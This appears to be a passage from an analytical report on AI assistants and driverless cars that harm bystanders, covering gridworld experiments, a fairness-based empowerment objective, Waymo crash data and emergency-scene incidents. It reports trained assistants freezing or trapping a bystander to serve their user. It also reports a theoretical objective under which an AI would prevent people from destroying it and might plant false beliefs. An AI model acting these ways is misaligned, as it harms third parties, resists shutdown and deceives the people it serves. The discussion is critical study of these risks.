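bystander disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

Each term sums the bystander's empowerment over an episode, with later steps counting for less. If the result is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

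Their experiments use a 5×5 grid with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal and get a new one when they reach it. The assistant can clear boxes out of the user's way. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts at random, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and trained two assistants in each layout, one to maximise the user's empowerment and the other to help the user reach their goal. Neither received any reward or penalty for what happened to the bystander. They compared both with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which each trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

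| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystanders lost control in various ways. One assistant that could only push boxes eventually stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner by a box because the user's goal never appeared there, so the assistant gained nothing by moving the box.

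In the last condition, the assistant could stop the bystander from moving for three steps at any time. The assistant that pursued the user's goal did this repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze her to remove it. This would fit how an independent learner treats other people, as part of its surroundings. They suggest that the assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone because its estimate of the user's future options already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

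Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments do not test them directly. One test would be to give the bystander a route that never crosses the user's. If the assistant still froze her, interference with the user could not be the reason.

The 96 percent figure and its contrast with 27 percent are striking, but the rates near 50 percent are harder to interpret. The definition counts any drop in empowerment, however small, so an assistant that made no systematic difference to bystanders could still disempower them in about half the layouts by chance. The baseline is also a random assistant, which sometimes moves a box out of the bystander's way and, in the last condition, sometimes freezes her, so the comparison does not show how she would have fared with no assistant.

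Yang and colleagues also prove that an assistant disempowers the bystander if it helps the user at the bystander's expense often enough that the bystander's losses outweigh any gains elsewhere. The theorem describes this mechanism precisely but does not predict how often it will occur.

As a first remedy, they trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, and tested it in 110 other layouts where people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. The assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts (96 percent). This is far above the rates for the same objective in the main experiment, so the rate clearly depends on the type of layout. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly lowered the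 user's reward, while the bystander's reward rose.

People can hardly avoid getting in each other's way on a 5×5 grid, so conflicts are probably more common there than in most real places. The simulated bystanders also plan their paths by a fixed method and never adapt to the assistant. A real person who kept finding a robot on her usual route might reduce the harm by learning a way around it or complaining to its owner, or she might stop coming, which would hide the harm.

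### Protecting the person with the fewest options

When people's empowerment is added up, a large gain for one person can outweigh the loss of another's last remaining choice. Suppose a user and a bystander each start with 1 bit of empowerment, and a plan would raise the user to 3 bits and leave the bystander with none. The total would rise from 2 to 3, so an assistant with the joint objective would carry out the plan.

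Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that rejects it. They measure each person's power, I, by how reliably that person could attain a wide range of possible goals, whatever the actual goals are. They then combine the results as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I), summed over all people

Each person's term is largest when they have little power, so the people with the fewest options have the most influence on the result. If ξ is 1, the plan above lowers P from 0 to about −0.17, so the assistant would leave things as they are, however much the user stood to gain. If ξ is 2, no gains for three other people who start with 1 bit each could make up for one person losing their last bit, but large enough gains for four could.

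Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a list of requirements, including that everyone counts equally and that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. Deriving it this way is more principled than choosing weights by hand, but someone still has to choose ξ. The formula also gives no priority to the person the machine is supposed to serve.

Heitzig and Potham's work is theoretical, and they expect such a machine to behave in some unwelcome ways. It would often prevent people from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if those beliefs helped them attain more goals. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

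### Who sets the weight

If passengers set w, many will probably set it low, because they save the 4 seconds and the wheelchair user who loses 12 has no say. Manufacturers face similar pressure because passengers are their customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* asks who would buy a car that always sacrificed its passengers to prevent a greater loss of life. It also asks whether drivers, unlike pedestrians on a sidewalk, have accepted a risk by driving, which would be a reason to favour the pedestrians.

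People may be more generous than these incentives suggest. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed a representative sample of Germans everyday traffic situations and asked how an automated car should drive. Participants were willing to take some risk themselves to benefit other road users. But they gave up nothing by answering generously in a survey, and people may choose differently when they are late and can change the car's settings.

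Engineers could instead learn the weight from recordings of human drivers. Sun and colleagues did this to predict drivers but doubt that it is the right way to decide how a car should behave, because the car would be only as considerate as people are now. They suggest that designers might make cars more courteous than people, especially when nobody is on board. If an empty car's 4 seconds count as only 1, the car yields to an ordinary walker at any w above one quarter and to the wheelchair user at any w above one twelfth.

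A regulator could also set one weight for every car, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted for the parameters of their safety rules. Some evidence supports a common standard. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared five strategies for courteous driving and found that traffic worked better under two of them when all cars were equally courteous than when the same average courtesy was spread unevenly. Courteous cars could also benefit from their own courtesy, particularly in heavy traffic.

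In the crossing example, the level of the standard matters as much as its uniformity. If every car has a w of 0.4, all of them yield to the wheelchair user. If half have 0.8 and half have zero, the average is the same but only half yield. But if every car has a w of 0.3, none yield, and she would be better off if half had 0.6 and half had zero, because half would then yield.

A regulator could check the weight without seeing the software. A car that goes ahead of the wheelchair user either has a weight w below one third or has underestimated her delay. To find out which, testers could have three ordinary walkers arrive together, each of whom would lose 4 seconds by stopping. Their combined delay would be 12 seconds, the same as hers, so a car with w above one third should yield to them. If it yields to the three walkers but not to the wheelchair user, the engineers need to correct its model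 of her.

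## What incidents on public streets show beyond collisions

Regulators cannot choose who walks in front of a car, so they have to judge the car by what happens on the street. Crashes are the easiest incidents to count, and driverless cars do well on that measure. Many complaints about robotaxis concern other things, such as blocking ambulances and ignoring hand signals.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities would have had about 93 crashes that injured a pedestrian. Its cars had 7, which is 93 percent fewer. They also had 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65. Across all kinds of injury crashes, they had 82 percent fewer than Waymo would expect from human drivers.

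Seven crashes is a small sample, but even allowing for chance, Waymo's rate is very unlikely to be above about 16 percent of the human rate. The human rate is less certain, because Waymo takes it from police reports and then raises it to account for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that adjustment, the number of crashes expected at the human rate would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's seven would still be 89 percent lower.

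The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers using crashes from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police and 81 percent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own, even though the IIHS researchers chose independently which crashes to count.

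The main dispute is about the human benchmark. IIHS found a reduction of 35 percent in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the reduction in injury crashes at 90 percent. The two figures cover different years and different kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the lower one may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, the same as their average across all cities. Waymo reports a larger reduction there because its estimate for human drivers is much higher, at 6.71 per million miles compared with 3.77 overall. It reasonably weights these estimates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but an error in the weighting would change the result.

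IIHS also criticises the federal reporting system for requiring companies to report crashes but not miles. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for its competitors. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

### How many injuries a better model could prevent

Human drivers are much better than any planner at guessing what a pedestrian wants, yet by Waymo's figures they injure pedestrians about 13 times as often per mile as its cars do. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, points out that people can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. The cars' advantage therefore probably comes mostly from always watching and braking promptly, and much less from a deep understanding of the people they avoid.

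Waymo's cars have one pedestrian injury crash per 39 million miles, so even a perfect model of pedestrians could prevent at most one such crash over that distance. The stronger reasons for improving the model have to come from delays, obstruction and near misses. The crash record does not show that a car could safely treat people as static objects, because Waymo's software forecasts people's paths and the record includes no comparison with the same cars using a simpler forecast.

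Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of those happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light, where no model of people would have helped much. Another six happened while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Yielding when the drivers behind don't expect it may protect one bystander but endanger another.

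When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious. In Palo Alto, a car turning right stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who had entered against a red light and rode into its side. The cyclist might have passed safely behind the car if it had kept moving. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

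Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, so it excludes the pickup's fall. The comparison is limited this way because police data leave out vehicles that were not hit.

### How to trace an incident to a model of people

To trace a robotaxi's failure, such as blocking a street, to its model of people, investigators first need a log of what the car detected, what it predicted and which plan it chose. News reports that the car blocked the street don't show what its software predicted about the people there. Investigators then need to rerun the same scene with only the model of people changed. If the car behaves well in the rerun, the model was a cause. If it makes the same mistake, they have to look at other possible causes, such as the sensors, the route, the speed rules or the staff who advise the car remotely.

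The Tempe investigation produced the log, but Uber changed several things at once in its rerun. Much less information is public about the incidents of 2026.

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out on 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

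The car appears to have broken a rule rather than made a wrong forecast. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus whether or not they can see a child, but the car abandoned this constraint after a person gave it one wrong answer. A better model of children could still have given the car a second reason to wait, since children often cross the road to reach a bus. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not yet give a probable cause.

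The problem had lasted for months. In December 2025, a month before this incident, Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 cars after the Austin school district reported Waymo cars passing stopped buses. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, says that Waymo was not entirely at fault in every case. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall has worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

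### Orders by hand signal

One way a gesture can affect a planner is as evidence about what a person will do. Suppose the walker in the crossing example waves the car on. Without the wave, the planner might estimate a 1 in 50 chance that she steps out, and the car yields. If the wave lowers that chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected loss from going is 1 second and the car goes. An ordinary forecast can take the wave into account, as long as the software detects it.

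A police officer's wave is an order to the driver and gives only incidental information about where the officer will walk. The officer may direct a car through a red light or onto the wrong side of the road. To obey, the planner has to drop constraints it normally applies to every plan. A planner that represents the officer only as a body to avoid has no way to do this. The car may even wait because the officer is standing near its path, when the officer wants it to move.

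In March 2026, a Waymo on its way to a passenger blocked the street as police and ambulance crews responded to a mass shooting in Austin's bar district. Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* describes a bystander's video in which an ambulance tries to get past while the car creeps forward. A police officer talks to the company through the car's speaker, and after at least a minute the car drives into a parking garage. A spokesperson for the ambulance service told Axios that the car "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance", but that this had no significant effect on patient care.

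A second blockage, minutes later, lasted longer. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances and, according to The Austin Chronicle, found four or five Waymos lined up at one end, with ambulances backing up behind them. Matt Holmes, a fire department battalion chief, said firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

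The traffic light went through several cycles in that time, so a red light alone does not explain why the cars stayed put. The software may not have recognised the gestures, or it may have recognised them but needed a remote assistant's approval before acting. Or it may have classified every way out as unsafe because of the people and vehicles around it, which would be an example of the freezing robot problem. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and it is unclear from the public accounts which is correct.

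Hawkins (2024), in *Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test*, reported on an independent evaluation that found Waymo's cars could detect emergency vehicles and respond to traffic officers' hand signals. The first explanation therefore cannot be as simple as software with no concept of a hand signal. A car might respond when one officer gives a clear signal at a junction and still fail at night among flashing lights, with several people gesturing at once.

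Designers also have a reason to be wary of making cars obey gestures, because anyone can stand in the road and wave, and some people already block robotaxis on purpose. A car that obeyed everyone would be easy to misdirect, so it has to judge who has authority. A remote assistant can help with that, but this causes delays in an emergency and requires police officers and firefighters to spend time on the phone. Making the software quicker to react to signs of an emergency also has risks. Understanding AI describes a crash in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind after it stopped for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed.

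### What regulators and companies did about first responders

On 8 July 2026, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. He said the agency would meet developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

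The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identifies Waymo as the target and reports that the company declined to comment. At that point NHTSA had not opened a formal safety investigation into the issue. Human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines or jail, but it was unclear how the agency would penalise a company for the same thing.

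Morrison's list covers several kinds of failure. Driving past flares or cones suggests a problem with the car's perception or with its rules for responding to what it perceives. Blocking an ambulance may also come from the planner's objective. If a stopped car's planner gives no weight to the people behind the car, a plan that holds up an ambulance for a minute scores the same as one that holds up nobody.

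Much of the response so far has been to teach people how to deal with the cars. Police and firefighters in San Antonio have received training and quick-reference guides on moving an unresponsive vehicle and contacting its company, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and Waymo met with both departments to introduce its vehicles. Dallas was still working out its procedures. Training helps crews clear a street sooner, but bystanders still have to make the effort. It also relies on the companies' remote staff, and Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated those operations, found that policies and qualifications vary widely between companies.

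California now lets police cite the operators of driverless cars, and Los Angeles officials reportedly support fines for robotaxis that obstruct traffic or emergency crews, according to San Francisco news site SFist's summary of a CNN investigation. Waymo told CNN that such incidents occur in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that it had cut its own emergency calls about passengers by more than half. A fine gives the company a reason to consider the delays its cars cause other people, even if its software does not get better at predicting them.

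### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

On the night of 4 July, large crowds came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge, and dozens of Waymos got stuck in and around the Presidio, a park at the bridge's southern end. Some stalled in the road, and tow trucks had to remove several. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

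Congestion certainly contributed. The bridge was closed, more people had come than the city expected, and many had driven. A witness described people stuck in traffic for hours.

A line of stalled Waymos blocked Edie Road, one of the connecting roads in San Francisco's Presidio, on July 4th. *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (Barmann, 2026) describes an email in which Uber's local policy head blamed Waymo for the congestion, arguing that a few blocked roads can affect the whole network in a place with few ways in and out. By 9 pm, 66 percent of Uber's drivers in the area were moving at 10 mph or less, twice the share on a busy Saturday the previous October.

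Uber competes with Waymo in San Francisco, so it has an interest in this explanation. Its figure also measures only how slow the traffic was, and would be just as high if congestion had stalled the Waymos as if the Waymos had caused the congestion. The photographs and videos of Edie Road are better evidence that stalled cars made things worse in at least one place. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, wants state regulators to consider keeping Waymos off the streets during major events, but even he called the stalled cars one part of a "stew of bad things".

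Waymo confirmed that some of its cars ran out of battery and needed towing, but did not say how many. An empty battery explains why a car stays put after the road clears, but not why it got stuck. Many people nearby also lost phone service. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicles, told ABC7 that a car without communications cannot get remote help and that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants. If 30 assistants spent five minutes on each car, helping 100 stuck cars would take about 20 minutes, even with a perfect connection.

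These causes can make each other worse. Slow traffic keeps cars out until their batteries run down, a dead car blocks a narrow road, and the blocked road slows everyone else. A fleet adds to the problem because cars with the same software are likely to get stuck in the same way at the same time, whereas human drivers will try different things.

None of this establishes that the planners misjudged the people around them. A planner that expected nobody to let it in could have frozen among merging cars and crowds of pedestrians, but human drivers were stuck too. Logs could settle the question by showing whether a stalled Waymo still had power and a usable gap ahead, and whether it stayed put because it predicted that someone would move into the gap. Waymo says it will apply what it learned to its operations.

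### Delivery robots and wheelchair users

When a robot blocks a wheelchair user, there is usually no collision to record. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, described in CityLab in 2019 how a delivery robot had stopped on the dropped kerb she needed to get out of the road. The traffic light changed while she was still in the street. The university paused tests of the robots after she complained.

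It usually makes sense for a robot to stand still when someone approaches, because most pedestrians can walk around it. But on a dropped kerb, it may block the only way up for a person in a wheelchair. Her account doesn't show whether this robot was following such a rule or was waiting for a gap in the traffic, regardless of whether she was there.

As at the crossing, giving weight to the wheelchair user's time helps only if the robot also predicts her delay accurately. Suppose the robot needs 2 seconds to back out of the way, and she has to wait 60 seconds in the road if it doesn't. The robot will move if it weights her time at more than 1/30 of its own. But if its model is based on people who walk, it may predict that she will step around it and lose only 1 second. It will then stay where it is at any weight below 2.

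Cheon and Shin's study of delivery robots in Seoul indirectly supports the concern about disabled pedestrians, because it shows how much these robots can rely on other people to get out of the way. It does not measure how often wheelchair or scooter users get stuck. To measure that, a study would have to record who stops, who reverses, who ends up in the road and how long each encounter takes them.

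Robotaxis draw similar complaints. According to SFist, the San Francisco incidents that CNN reviewed included close calls with wheelchair users, schoolchildren and crossing guards. Such reports come from complaints and videos, so they show that these encounters happen, but not how often. An Arizona bill would have helped by requiring companies to report near misses to regulators, but it did not advance.

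### The child in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's preliminary report from March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was driving at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road in front of it, hidden by a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She had minor injuries.

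Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to come into view and braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

If those figures are right, the car reacted very well once its sensors could detect the child. It could not forecast her path before then. Modeling a pedestrian's goals helps only after the software has detected a pedestrian, or at least inferred that one may be there.

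Waymo's comparison also leaves out whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past a line of cars at school drop-off time. It puts the human driver in the same situation as the car and compares only how well each brakes from there. The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

Small differences in speed matter a great deal here. For a car that brakes at a steady rate,

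speed at impact² = starting speed² − 2 × braking rate × braking distance

Braking reduced the square of the car's speed, in mph, by 17² − 6² = 253. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car going 15 mph before it reached her, because 15² is only 225. It would have done so for any starting speed below about 15.9 mph. This assumes that she appeared at the same distance from the car, but it suggests that driving 2 mph slower would have avoided the collision.

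Slowing from 17 mph to 15 adds less than 2 seconds to a 100-metre drive. With the crossing example's penalty of 1,000 seconds for a collision, slowing down is worthwhile if there is more than about a 1 in 570 chance that a child will run out at a distance where the lower speed would prevent a collision. If the designer sets the penalty for hitting a child at a million seconds, the threshold is about 1 in 570,000. The planner therefore needs an estimate of how likely hidden children are. A model of goals could supply part of it, since a car in a queue outside a school probably contains a child who wants to get to the other side of the road. A rule that sets a low speed near schools at drop-off time would have much the same effect.

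According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and the agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", including whether it keeps to posted speed limits around schools. The NTSB's preliminary account does not determine a probable cause. On the facts so far, the most likely fault is in how the software chooses the car's speed when people may be hidden from the sensors.
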